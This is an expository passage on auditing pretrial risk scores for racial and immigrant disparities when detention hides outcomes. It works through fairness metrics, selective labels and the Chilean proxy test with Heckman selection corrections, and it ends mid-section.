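# Auditing Pretrial Risk Scores for Group Disparities When Detention Hides Outcomes

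## Why can nobody see how accurate a pretrial risk score is for everyone?

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a person accused of a crime is to miss court or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60 percent of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use such scores.

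The score informs a judge's decision about whether a defendant, whom the law still presumes innocent, spends the weeks or months that can pass between charge and trial at home or in jail. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), an economic study of New York City's courts, describes hearings that usually take a few minutes, over a video link to the detention center. The judge sees the charge, the criminal record and a release recommendation, and can let the defendant go on a promise to return, require bail, order supervision, or refuse bail altogether.

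For federal courts, the U.S. Code's chapter *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) sets the order in which the judge must consider these options. Release on a simple promise or an unsecured bond comes first, unless it would not reasonably assure that the defendant returns to court or would endanger someone. The judge then looks for the least restrictive conditions that would be enough, such as a curfew or regular reporting. Detention is lawful only if no combination of conditions is enough, although for some serious charges the law presumes that none is and leaves the defendant to rebut the presumption. State rules differ. During the years that Arnold and colleagues studied, New York told judges setting bail to consider only the risk of a missed court date, not the risk of new crime. At all of these hearings, the judge has to predict what the defendant would do if released,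 not decide guilt or punishment.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) calculates pretrial risk scores from nine facts about the defendant. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the organization that helps courts adopt the tool, lists them: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, any other pending charge, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any past sentence to incarceration. The PSA uses these facts to forecast separately whether the defendant will miss a hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime. The scores can be calculated by hand. For missed hearings, a pending charge adds one point, a prior conviction adds one, an older missed hearing adds one, and recent missed hearings add up to four. A conversion table then turns the total into a score from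 1 to 6. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and the judge makes the final decision.

New York City uses its own eight-factor Release Assessment, and CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026) announced a March 2026 update to the court-appearance rates behind it. Federal pretrial officers use an instrument whose inputs include age, criminal history, education and employment, according to the American Bar Association.

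The designers of such a tool decide how many points a missed hearing deserves by looking at what happened to earlier defendants. The PSA's developers had about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, and they chose factors by how well each one predicted missed hearings and arrests among people on pretrial release. The problem starts there, because this method leaves out people who stayed in detention.

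### What the files hold

For each defendant, let G be the defendant's group (race, in most of the studies) and S the risk score. Let D be the outcome of the pretrial decision, with D = 1 if the person goes free before trial and D = 0 if the person stays in jail. A defendant who cannot pay bail therefore counts as D = 0, whatever the judge intended.

Y* is the defendant's *misconduct potential*. It equals 1 if the person would miss court or be arrested again after being released, and 0 if not. Because Y* describes what would happen after release, it exists for everyone, including people who are never released. Similarly, a glass has some fragility even if nobody drops it.

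Court files do not contain Y*. They contain *recorded misconduct*, Y, and the relation between the two is

Y = D × Y*

because a person in jail has no opportunity to skip a hearing or pick up a new arrest on the street. The files for any defendant then look like one of these rows.

| Defendant | Group G | Score S | Decision D | Recorded Y | Potential Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct on file | known | known | 1 | 0 | 0 |
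| Released, misconduct on file | known | known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detained | known | known | 0 | 0, automatically | unknown |

An analyst who takes the zero in the bottom row at face value will wrongly conclude that detained people behave perfectly. Dropping the row avoids that mistake but limits the analysis to released people.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. In 73 percent of them, the defendant went free before trial, which leaves about 160,000 cases with no outcome.

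Researchers call this situation *selective labels* because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone records. In machine learning, a "label" is the true answer attached to a past case. Two papers with overlapping authors gave the problem its present form. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) described it for a machine-learning audience, using bail as the running example, and proposed a way to compare algorithms with human decision-makers despite it. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) encountered it as economists in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, when they asked whether an algorithm could make better jail-or-release decisions than judges.

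The usual way to handle missing outcomes is to estimate them for detained defendants from released defendants with similar records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives a reason why this can fail here, which is that judges decide whom to detain by trying to predict the same outcomes that detention hides. If judges have any skill at this, the defendants they detain are riskier than released defendants with similar records. For some kinds of case, judges release nobody, so there are no similar released defendants to compare. Judges may also act on information that no database holds, such as how a defendant comes across in the hearing, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) accounts for this in its analysis. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), the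 other ways of filling in missing outcomes all depend on assumptions that no one can verify.

Local checks of a score have the same problem. In *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) tested the PSA on 7,077 people booked into jail in the Oregon county that includes Portland. The share with a warrant for a missed hearing rose from 14.5 percent in the lowest score group to 43.2 percent in the highest. This pattern is useful to the county, whose judges use the score only to decide how closely to monitor people they release. But a person who stays in jail until the case closes cannot get such a warrant. Any validation has to either count such people as successes or leave them out, and neither choice gives the rate at which they would have missed court.

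### Four ways to grade a score

"Accurate for everyone" can mean several things, and checking each one requires different missing information. Suppose the court calls a defendant high risk when the score S reaches a cutoff c.

*Calibration* asks whether a score carries the same meaning across groups. A score is calibrated if, for every value s, the misconduct rate

P(Y* = 1 | S = s, G = g)

is the same whichever group g is. (P(A | B) is the share of cases with A among cases with B.) Some authors also require the rate to match a probability that the score announces, but the PSA's 1-to-6 scale announces none.

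The *true positive rate* is the share of defendants who would commit misconduct whom the score flags as high risk:

TPR(g) = P(S ≥ c | Y* = 1, G = g)

The *false positive rate* is the share of defendants who would not commit misconduct whom the score flags anyway:

FPR(g) = P(S ≥ c | Y* = 0, G = g)

An *unwarranted disparity* is a difference in treatment or recommendation between groups with the same misconduct potential. Arnold and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, turn this into a single number by averaging the gaps in the two error rates. They work with recommendations to release; in terms of high-risk flags, for Black and white defendants (b and w), their measure is

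Δ = (1 − μ) × [FPR(b) − FPR(w)] + μ × [TPR(b) − TPR(w)]

where μ is the share of all defendants with Y* = 1. If Δ is positive, the score flags Black defendants more often than white defendants who would behave the same way on release.

The choice to compare people with equal Y*, rather than equal criminal records, comes from American discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule applied to everyone, but it shut out most Black workers and had little to do with how well anyone did the job. Arnold and colleagues (2022) reason that misconduct potential is a legitimate basis for treating people differently in a bail hearing, as job performance was in *Griggs*. A raw gap in detention rates doesn't account for misconduct potential, so it has *omitted-variable bias* if the groups differ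 in risk. Adjusting for criminal history can introduce *included-variable bias*, because biased policing may have shaped that history, and the adjustment then hides the part of the disparity that results from it.

All four measures contain Y*, so computing any of them for the full population requires the outcomes of detained people. This is easiest to miss for calibration, because it only compares people who share a score. Take 200 invented defendants with a score of 5, half from group A and half from group B. Eighty from A and 40 from B are released, and a quarter of the released people in each group commit misconduct, so the score is calibrated at 5 in the files. The same files are compatible with different true rates, depending on what the detained people would have done. If 40 percent of them in each group would have committed misconduct, the true rates are 28 percent for A and 34 percent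 for B. If the detained people were instead the safer ones, say because lack of bail money kept them in jail, and only 10 percent would have committed misconduct, the gap reverses, with true rates of 22 percent for A and 16 percent for B.

For the error rates the hole is a little smaller than it looks. Arnold and colleagues (2021) show that nobody has to learn each detained person's Y*. Two averages per group are enough: μ(g), the share of the group with misconduct potential, and ρ(g), the share of the group that the score flags and that also has misconduct potential. Then

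TPR(g) = ρ(g) / μ(g)

FPR(g) = [share flagged(g) − ρ(g)] / [1 − μ(g)]

and the share flagged is known, because every defendant has a score. With two groups that makes four unknown numbers in place of 160,000 unknown outcomes. They are still unknown, though, and no amount of extra data on released defendants alone will pin them down.

### Why a score usually cannot pass every test

Even an auditor who could see every outcome would have to choose between calibration and equal error rates, because the two generally cannot both hold when the groups' misconduct rates differ.

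Suppose a score has only two values, and each group has 1,000 defendants. In both groups, 60 percent of the people the score flags would commit misconduct, as would 20 percent of the rest, so the score is calibrated. The overall misconduct rate is 30 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, which means the score must flag 250 people in A and 500 in B. In A, it flags 150 of the 300 people who would commit misconduct, a true positive rate of 50 percent, and 100 of the 700 who would not, a false positive rate of 14 percent. In B, the true positive rate is 75 percent (300 of 400) and the false positive rate is 33 percent (200 of 600). Δ is about 21 percentage points against group B, even though each score value corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

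The arithmetic behind this is general. Among flagged people in a group, the odds of misconduct equal

[TPR / FPR] × [μ(g) / (1 − μ(g))]

so if both error rates match across groups and μ(g) does not, flagged people in the two groups cannot have the same misconduct rate. The escapes are equal misconduct rates or a score that never errs. Arnold and colleagues (2021) estimate misconduct rates of 34.6 percent for white and 43.6 percent for Black defendants in New York City, so the first escape looks closed there. (They are careful to add, in the 2022 paper, that such a gap need not be innate: over-policing of Black neighborhoods, or discrimination in housing and jobs, could produce it.)

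The choice between these measures depends on values as much as statistics. A judge has good reason to want a score of 5 to mean the same risk for every defendant. Defendants who would have come to every hearing have good reason to object if their chance of being wrongly flagged depends on race. The legal argument from *Griggs* favors comparing defendants with the same Y*, but Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, acknowledge that a score that passes their test will generally fail at least one other definition of fairness.

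### Two things that go by the name of proxy

People who criticize risk scores often say that a score relies on proxies, and they can mean either of two quite separate complaints.

A *risk proxy* is a variable, a set of variables or a score that stands in for misconduct potential at the time of the decision, such as a prior felony conviction or a PSA score of 5. A risk proxy is a problem when its relationship to Y* differs between groups. Arnold and colleagues (2024) find that Black defendants in New York City are more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, so a score that adds points for the conviction raises Black defendants' scores relative to those of equally risky white defendants.

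The other proxy is for the outcome, where an arrest record stands in for what a released person actually did. The PSA counts a missed hearing only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so fewer absences count in a court that tolerates them. The PSA also counts a citation or summons as a new arrest, while Lovins and Magnuson counted only jail bookings. A released defendant who gets a citation and goes home is therefore a failure under the PSA's definition but a success in the Multnomah County data.

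Solving one of these problems would leave the other in place. If judges released everyone for a year, every defendant would have a recorded outcome, so there would be no selective labels. But police might still arrest people from one group more readily for the same behavior, and any such difference would affect even a full set of Y* because Y* is defined partly by new arrests. A perfect record of what released people did would still not show what detained people would have done if released.

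Auditors still have outcomes only for released defendants. Economists studying pretrial decisions in Chile have proposed a test that uses these outcomes to check whether recorded characteristics are good enough stand-ins for risk. But can auditors also use them to check a risk score, or the arrest records used to grade it?

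## How does the Chilean test use released defendants to check risk proxies?

The Chilean test began as a check on a study of judges, not of a risk score. In *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System*, Domínguez, Grau and Vergara asked whether judges in Chile detain immigrants before trial more readily than Chileans who pose the same risk. They could not observe that risk directly, so they used criminal records as proxies. To test whether these proxies were good enough, they used the misconduct of the defendants whom judges released. The 2022 study is still a working paper, and in July 2026 Domínguez listed an updated draft online under current research, not publications.

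### Nearly 700,000 arraignments

In Chile, a judge decides at the arraignment hearing whether to detain an arrested person until trial. Chilean judges do not ordinarily set money bail, so the decision is nearly yes-or-no, and D = 0 means the judge chose detention.

Within a given court and year, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so two similar defendants can face a strict judge and a lenient one for reasons unrelated to either of them. This will also matter for the proxy test. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Sentencing Outcomes* (Dominguez and Lazcano, 2025) uses the same near-random assignment to estimate how detention in Chile affects later sentences.

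The data come from Chile's Public Defender Office, whose files cover more than 95 percent of the country's criminal cases. Domínguez and colleagues started with 3,571,230 cases from 2008 to 2017 and kept 699,368. The largest group they removed was 1,233,909 hearings that followed a legal summons, because judges probably have different information in those cases. They removed another 942,677 cases involving types of crime for which judges detain fewer than 5 percent of defendants, because those cases leave little decision to study. They also dropped juveniles, cases that lasted over two years, and defendants represented only by private lawyers.

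Immigrants account for 6,362 of the remaining cases, less than 1 percent. Their records are much cleaner than those of Chileans, at least in Chilean files.

| | Chileans | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 693,006 | 6,362 |
| Released before trial | 84% | 77% |
| Any earlier prosecution | 68% | 41% |
| Any earlier conviction | 65% | 39% |
| Any earlier pretrial misconduct | 40% | 22% |
| Misconduct in this case, among the released | 29% | 24% |

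Misconduct here means a missed hearing or a new arrest between the start and the end of the case. Missed hearings are about equally common in the two groups (17 and 16 percent of released defendants), but new arrests are more common among Chileans (19 percent) than immigrants (13 percent).

### A release gap that grows with controls

Let G = 1 for an immigrant and G = 0 for a Chilean. The study's first regression is

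D = α₀ + αG + aX + error

where X is a list of controls, a is a list of weights, one for each control, and α is the difference in release rates between immigrants and Chileans with the same X. A negative α means that judges release immigrants less often.

The most important controls describe the defendant's record and the current charge: whether the defendant was prosecuted before, how many times, how serious the last prosecution was, any earlier pretrial misconduct or conviction, and which of nine types of crime the current case involves. The researchers left out age, income and neighborhood, which a judge might see, to avoid included-variable bias. This bias could arise if, for example, judges treat people from a certain district harshly and many immigrants live there.

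Without controls, the release rate is 6.7 percentage points lower for immigrants than for Chileans. Controlling for criminal history widens the gap to 10.3 points, because immigrants have cleaner records than the average Chilean defendant and so should be released more often. Adding controls for the judge, the attorney, and the court and year brings it to 8.7 points, which is the study's main estimate. That is a large gap, since Chilean judges detain only about 16 percent of all defendants.

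Most of the gap comes from people with no earlier prosecution in Chile. In this group, immigrants are 13.2 percentage points less likely to be released than Chileans, compared with 1.9 points among people with an earlier prosecution. A clean record raises the average defendant's chance of release by about 12 points, so immigrants benefit very little from having one. The gap is also large in drug cases, at 35 points.

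Domínguez and colleagues explain the pattern by the fact that judges cannot see any criminal record from an immigrant's country of origin. Judges seem to assume that one exists. The researchers count the result as discrimination whether it comes from accurate generalizations about immigrants, wrong beliefs or hostility, and they use a separate outcome test on borderline releases to examine the motives. But perhaps many immigrants with no Chilean record do have a long foreign one. Immigrants would then be riskier than Chileans with the same X, and some of the 8.7 points would be omitted-variable bias.

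Arnold and colleagues avoided this problem in New York by estimating each group's average misconduct potential from differences between judges. This method requires many judges who have each handled many cases from the smaller group, and Chile had too few immigrant defendants for this.

### What the release data can say about missing factors

The first reply to the skeptic uses only the release decisions. It follows a method published in 2019 by the economist Emily Oster, who extended earlier work by Altonji, Elder and Taber. The premise is that if adding the risk factors in the files changes the estimated gap, adding the missing ones would probably change it in a related way.

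To make this precise, let W₁ be the part of the release decision that comes from the observed controls and W₂ the part that comes from unobserved risk factors. The method assumes that

δ × Cov(W₁, G) / Var(W₁) = Cov(W₂, G) / Var(W₂)

Cov measures how two quantities move together, and Var measures how much one of them varies. When δ = 1, the unobserved factors have the same relation to immigrant status as the observed ones, relative to their variance. When δ is negative, the two relations have opposite signs. The analyst also has to choose R_max, the share of variation in release that observed and unobserved factors would explain together. The observed controls explain 19 percent of that variation.

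Neither number can be estimated, so Domínguez and colleagues tried a range of both.

| R_max | Gap if δ = −1 | Gap if δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −8.1 points | −9.3 points |
| 0.50 | −5.6 points | −12.1 points |
| 0.75 | −3.3 points | −15.1 points |
| 1.00 | −1.2 points | −18.5 points |

The observed controls already widened the gap, so any positive δ widens it further. A negative δ narrows it, but even the most extreme combination leaves a gap of 1.2 points.

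A negative δ requires people with low-risk records to have high-risk hidden traits. This isn't so strange here, though the researchers call it counterintuitive, because an immigrant may have an empty Chilean file and a long foreign one. The researchers' own account of the judges also depends on foreign records being invisible. The bounds are therefore more reassuring about ordinary missing variables than about hidden foreign records, which are the skeptic's concern. We cannot tell from release decisions alone whether those records make immigrants riskier, but what released people went on to do is at least some evidence.

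### Why immigrant status should predict nothing

Suppose there is one risk factor, U, that the files lack. It could be a foreign criminal record, with U = 1 for people who have one. The complete equations for release and misconduct potential would be

D = α₀ + αG + aX + rU + ξ

Y* = β₀ + βG + bX + mU + ε

Here r is the effect of U on release and m is its effect on misconduct. The term ξ covers influences on judges that are unrelated to risk, and ε is the part of misconduct that no recorded or hidden risk factor predicts.

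The proxies are complete if X and U together capture a defendant's risk. In that case β = 0, because once an analyst knows X and U, learning that the defendant is an immigrant does not help predict misconduct.

The analyst does not have U, though, and has to run both regressions on G and X alone. The standard formula for omitted-variable bias gives what the coefficient on G will then be, on average:

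release regression: α + r × k

misconduct regression: 0 + m × k

The number k is the difference in U between immigrants and Chileans with the same X. It is the same in both lines because both regressions omit U for the same people, and the test depends on this. If the misconduct regression gives a coefficient of zero and U affects misconduct (m is not zero), then k must be zero. The bias r × k in the release regression is then also zero, so the estimated release gap is the true α.

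If m is zero, U is unrelated to misconduct and is therefore not a risk factor. A judge who detains people because of U treats defendants with equal misconduct potential differently. If U is more common among immigrants, the resulting difference in detention belongs in the measured disparity.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the share of people with a hidden foreign record is 10 percentage points higher among immigrants than among Chileans with the same file, and that such a record raises the chance of misconduct by 20 points and lowers the chance of release by 30 points. The misconduct regression would then show immigrants to be 2 points more likely to commit misconduct than Chileans with the same file. The release regression would overstate the true gap in release rates by 3 points, so a gap of 5.7 points would appear as 8.7. An analyst who saw the 2-point difference in misconduct would know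 not to trust the 8.7-point estimate.

### Released defendants are not a random sample

The argument so far assumes a regression of Y* that includes everyone, but the files contain outcomes only for released people. Running it on them alone, without correction, can bias the result in either direction.

Suppose 100 Chileans and 100 immigrants have identical files, and 30 people in each group would commit misconduct if released. Judges detain 10 of the Chileans, including 6 of those 30, and 20 of the immigrants, including 12 of those 30. Of the 90 released Chileans, 24 commit misconduct, or 27 percent. Of the 80 released immigrants, 18 do, or 22.5 percent. The groups are equally risky, but the released immigrants look safer because judges screened them harder, so the test would reject good proxies.

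Now suppose 35 of the immigrants are risky and judges detain 14 of them. Then 21 of the 80 released immigrants, or 26 percent, commit misconduct, almost the same rate as among the Chileans. This time the immigrants are riskier than their files indicate, and the test would not detect this.

Domínguez and colleagues therefore apply a selection correction from labor economics. James Heckman was studying women's labor supply, where wages are recorded only for women with jobs, who are not a random sample of all women. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats the resulting error as a case of a variable missing from a regression. An analyst who can estimate that variable can add it and then use ordinary regression.

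### The two steps of the Heckman correction

The first step is a model of who goes free, and it uses all defendants, detained ones included. A defendant goes free if

c₀ + c₁G + c₂X + c₃Z + v > 0

The sum without v is the *release index*, which the analyst can estimate from the files. The term v stands for everything else that influenced the judge's decision, such as the defendant's manner at the hearing. If v follows a standard bell curve, the probability of release is Φ(index), where Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x. This is a probit model.

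Z contains variables that affect release but do not belong in a model of misconduct. Domínguez and colleagues use judge leniency, the quality of the public attorney, and the squares of both. They measure a judge's leniency by comparing the release rate in that judge's other cases with the norm for the same court and year. They leave out the current case so that the defendant's own result does not affect the measure. They rate each attorney in the same way, by how often judges release the attorney's other clients.

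From the release index the analyst then calculates the correction term:

λ = φ(index) / Φ(index)

where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. This ratio is the average value of v among people with that index who went free. For a defendant whose file gives a 95 percent chance of release, λ is 0.11. Nearly everyone with such a file goes home, so the release reveals hardly anything about the person. For a defendant with a 50 percent chance, λ is 0.80, because a judge who released this person probably saw something favorable that is not in the file.

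The second step is the misconduct regression, on the roughly 585,000 released defendants, with λ as an extra variable:

Y = β₀ + βG + bX + θλ + error

The coefficient θ reflects how the hidden reasons for release relate to the hidden causes of misconduct. If judges are good at assessing risk, people released despite a low predicted chance of release commit less misconduct than expected from their files, and θ is negative. With λ in the regression, β estimates the difference in misconduct between immigrants and Chileans with the same X among all defendants, not just those released. If the proxies are good, β should be zero.

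Keeping Z, the judge's leniency, out of the second step gives λ some variation that doesn't come from G and X. Without Z, the index would depend only on G and X, which are already in the misconduct regression, and λ would be little more than a curved version of them. The analyst could then separate its effect from theirs only by trusting the exact shape of the curve. With Z, two defendants with the same file have different values of λ if one drew a strict judge and the other a lenient one. If people released by lenient judges commit more misconduct than people with the same files released by strict judges, the difference shows how risky the defendants are whom only the lenient judges release.

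This requires leniency to strongly affect release, and it does. The F-statistic for the judge and attorney variables, which measures how strongly they jointly predict release, is 969.6, and economists usually want at least about 10. The method also assumes that the judge and attorney don't affect a defendant's misconduct potential, and that v and the hidden causes of misconduct follow a joint bell curve.

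The release model is nonlinear and works poorly with a separate term for every court in every year, so the Chilean test instead controls for each court's number of judges, number of prosecutions and average release rate in each year. Making the same substitution in the first regression changed the release gap from 8.7 to 8.4 points, so it seems to matter little.

### What the test found

The coefficient on immigrant status in the misconduct regression depends heavily on which controls are included. The standard errors in the last column measure how much the estimate would typically vary by chance.

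| Controls in the misconduct regression | Immigrants compared with Chileans | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.8 points | 0.7 |
| Court-level facts | −9.0 points | 0.7 |
| Criminal record and type of crime | −1.2 points | 0.6 |
| All of these | −0.8 points | 0.6 |

After the selection correction but without controls, immigrants are 7.8 percentage points less likely to commit misconduct. Criminal records and type of crime account for about 85 percent of that difference. With all the controls, the difference is 0.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Domínguez and colleagues conclude that the proxies capture the difference in risk between the groups well enough to support the estimated release gap of 8.7 points.

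The small remaining coefficient is negative, which also supports their case. If hidden foreign records made immigrants riskier than their Chilean files suggest, it would be positive. Taken at face value, the negative coefficient means immigrants are slightly safer than Chileans with the same file. A judge who saw everything should therefore release them slightly more often, so the 8.7-point figure understates the disparity.

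The 95 percent confidence interval, about −2.0 to +0.4 points, also gives a rough idea of how much hidden risk is compatible with the result. At the top of that range, m × k is 0.4 points, so r × k could account for the whole release gap only if the hidden factor affected release more than twenty times as strongly as it affected misconduct. A real risk factor like that is hard to think of, but the calculation is only as reliable as the selection correction it uses.

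The researchers therefore repeated the test with three versions of a correction that does not assume a bell curve. Each replaces λ with more flexible functions of the estimated release model. With all the controls, two versions give estimates of −0.6 and −0.5 points, which are not distinguishable from zero. The third gives −3.0 points, with a standard error of 0.6, which is clearly different from zero. The proxies fail the test under that version, but the error makes the estimated discrimination too small, so none of the versions supports the skeptic.

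### Splitting the gaps in two

The last check is a *Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, named after three researchers who developed it to compare the averages of two groups. It splits a gap into a part that comes from the groups having different characteristics and a part that comes from the same characteristics going with different results. The analyst fits a separate regression in each group. With the groups numbered 1 and 0, average results R₁ and R₀, average characteristics X₁ and X₀, and regression weights w₁ and w₀, the gap is

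R₁ − R₀ = (X₁ − X₀) × w₁ + X₀ × (w₁ − w₀)

The first product is the explained part and the second is the unexplained part. Domínguez and colleagues apply this to release and then to misconduct among released defendants, using criminal record and type of crime as the characteristics for both. They do this with the raw data and again after removing differences between courts and years. The figures below are for Chileans minus immigrants, in percentage points.

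| | Release, raw | Release, within court and year | Misconduct, raw | Misconduct, within court and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gap | 6.7 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Explained | −3.6 | −5.6 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Unexplained | 10.3 | 8.5 | −1.4 | −0.1 |

Based on their recorded characteristics, Chilean defendants should be released 3.6 percentage points less often than immigrants. They are actually released 6.7 points more often, which leaves a gap of 10.3 points unexplained. Among released defendants, the same characteristics explain roughly all of the gap in misconduct. If judges detained immigrants because of a risk factor missing from the data, that factor should also create an unexplained gap in misconduct, but the unexplained gap there is small.

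The −1.4 in the raw data means that released immigrants committed misconduct slightly more often than Chileans with similar records, the opposite of what the corrected regressions show. Its standard error is 0.8, so it may be chance, and it nearly disappears in comparisons within the same court and year. The decomposition is also weaker evidence than the corrected regressions because it doesn't correct for which defendants judges release. In the extreme case the paper describes, judges release only people without some hidden trait, so comparing released defendants could not reveal that the trait matters, because none of them would have it.

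### Choosing which controls to keep

Comparing the release and misconduct regressions also helps with the opposite problem, a control that hides part of the disparity. Controlling for a good risk proxy should shrink the misconduct gap between the groups. Controlling for criminal record and type of crime shrinks it from 7.8 points to 1.2, but with the court-level controls it is 9.0 points. Yet controlling for court and year alone cuts the release gap from 6.7 points to 3.0.

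If controlling for a variable shrinks the release gap but doesn't account for any difference in misconduct, that variable is probably one of the ways the disparity arises. Domínguez and colleagues suggest that immigrants' cases tend to go to stricter courts. If so, the comparison should not adjust for the court, and the better estimate of the release gap is the 10.3 points that remain after controlling only for record and type of crime. They kept 8.7 points as their main figure because it is more cautious.

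## When does the proxy test mislead?

Because the misconduct coefficient of −0.8 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero, Domínguez and colleagues infer that their 8.7-point release gap has no omitted-variable bias. This inference can be wrong for several reasons. In Chile, most of the likely errors would make the estimated discrimination too small, but an auditor in another court could not assume the same.

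### A small coefficient still leaves a range

A test can fail to reject zero because the true difference is tiny or because the sample is too small to detect it. In Chile, with 4,900 released immigrants, the 95 percent interval runs from −2.0 to +0.4 points.

The 8.7 points understate the disparity over most of that range and overstate it only above zero. The size of the error depends on how strongly the hidden factors affect release compared with misconduct.

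| Hidden difference in misconduct | True release gap if the factors affect release as much as misconduct | True release gap if they affect release twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 points | 10.7 points | 12.7 points |
| −0.8 points | 9.5 points | 10.3 points |
| +0.4 points | 8.3 points | 7.9 points |

Ordinary sampling error does not threaten the Chilean finding, but it could threaten a smaller study. With 490 released immigrants instead of 4,900, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, and proxies that left immigrants 3 points riskier than their files suggest would still pass about two times in three. The test is therefore easiest to pass with little data. Auditors can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand how large a hidden difference they would tolerate, then checking that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

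The coefficient is also an average over different kinds of defendants. About 60 percent of the immigrants have no earlier case in Chile, and most of the release gap comes from people with no earlier prosecution. If the immigrants with no earlier case were 2 points more likely to commit misconduct than Chileans with no earlier case, and the other 40 percent were 5 points less likely, the average would be 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5, which is exactly −0.8. An auditor who suspects hidden foreign records should run the test separately on people with no earlier case in Chile, although the smaller sample would make it less precise.

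### What else judges and attorneys do

The selection correction works only if leniency changes who is released and does not affect misconduct in any other way. Near-random assignment makes the defendants who face strict and lenient judges similar, but judges can still influence what released defendants do later.

Release conditions are one reason the proxy test might mislead, since they can affect whether defendants miss hearings or face new cases. According to U.S. Courts, 79 percent of defendants released in the federal system between 2011 and 2018 had conditions on their release, which can include drug testing or home confinement. *Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera 2022) studies judges in Cook County, Illinois, who choose between release, electronic monitoring and jail. It finds that monitoring reduced missed hearings and new low-level cases compared with plain release, but led to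 new cases for breaking the terms of the bond. Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky program that automatically released low-level arrestees without bail. The program raised missed hearings by 3.3 percentage points, and its effects came partly from changes in the type of bail and the speed of release. However, the research organization MDRC reports that most earlier studies of special release conditions had methodological limitations and that their findings were mixed.

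An attorney who is good at winning release may also be good at reminding clients about their next hearing. Many US courts send such reminders, and the Criminal Justice Innovation Lab at the University of North Carolina has reviewed the research on whether reminders and other support programs reduce missed hearings. The Chilean data identify the attorney assigned to the arraignment, so this concern applies mainly when that attorney stays on the case.

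By a rough calculation, a 2-point effect of supervision on misconduct could be enough to mislead the test. Suppose a strict judge releases 80 percent of similar defendants and a lenient judge releases 87 percent. The correction term λ is 0.35 for the people the strict judge releases and 0.24 for those the lenient judge releases. Suppose the lenient judge also imposes more supervision, which lowers misconduct by 2 points. An analyst would take the lower misconduct as a sign that the extra people released are fairly safe, and would overestimate θ by about 0.02 / (0.35 − 0.24), or 0.18. Judges release immigrants less often than Chileans with the same file, so the immigrants' λ is higher by about 0.13. The error in θ then lowers the immigrant coefficient by 0.18 × 0.13, or about 2.4 points, so a true coefficient of +1.6 would appear as −0.8.

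This assumes that only differences between judges and attorneys determine θ, so it somewhat overstates the problem. The error reverses if lenient judges impose less supervision than strict ones. Immigrants would then look riskier than they are, and the release gap would again understate the disparity.

Domínguez and colleagues state this requirement as an assumption. Arnold and colleagues also need it in New York, and they defend it while calling it "fundamentally untestable". They point out that a bail judge makes only one decision in a case and that pretrial misconduct happens soon afterward, which leaves the judge few other ways to affect it. They also cite studies in which the amount of money bail had no separate effect on defendants. Chile has no money bail, so judges there can't affect misconduct through it, but none of this covers supervision.

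Auditors can still look for signs that the proxy test is misleading by checking defendants whom nearly every judge would release. A judge's leniency can hardly change which of these defendants go free, so misconduct among them should not vary with the judge. The Chilean researchers removed cases involving crimes for which judges rarely detain anyone, and those cases would suit this check well. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind studies that compare judges and describes other tests of those assumptions.

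### The choice of correction

The second step of the correction needs some function of the estimated release model, and the choice of function matters more than sampling error does. The three flexible versions start from the same estimate of how the unexplained part of judges' decisions is distributed. Model I uses the predicted density and its square. Models II and III first put that prediction through one of two formulas taken from the bell curve. Domínguez and colleagues report these estimates for immigrants compared with Chileans:

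| Version | No controls | Criminal record, type of crime and court | 95 percent interval with these controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model I | −9.1 points | −3.0 points | −4.2 to −1.8 |
| Model II | −8.1 points | −0.6 points | −1.8 to +0.6 |
| Model III | −8.0 points | −0.5 points | −1.7 to +0.7 |

The intervals for Models I and III don't overlap, although both models use the same defendants and controls. The interval for any single model therefore understates the uncertainty. Domínguez and colleagues conclude that the three models agree, because the controls remove most of the misconduct gap in each. That is the general pattern, but a third of the gap remains under Model I. The finding still holds because all three estimates are negative. If Model I had given +3.0, the choice of model could have determined whether the proxies were acceptable.

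All of these corrections also assume that the hidden reasons for release are related to misconduct in the same way for both groups. Over 99 percent of the sample is Chilean, so θ is in practice the Chilean value. The researchers explain the release gap by saying that judges know less about immigrants, which would make judges' hidden reasons less informative about them. Arnold and colleagues found a similar pattern in New York, where judges had less precise information about Black defendants' risk than about white defendants'. With λ around 0.4 for released immigrants, a difference of only 0.05 between the groups' values of θ would shift the immigrant coefficient by 2 points. If θ is negative for Chileans and closer to zero for immigrants, the test makes immigrants look riskier than they are, so this error too would hide discrimination.

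### Hidden factors that cancel out

The argument for the test assumed one hidden factor, U. If there are two, their effects on misconduct can cancel out even when their effects on release do not.

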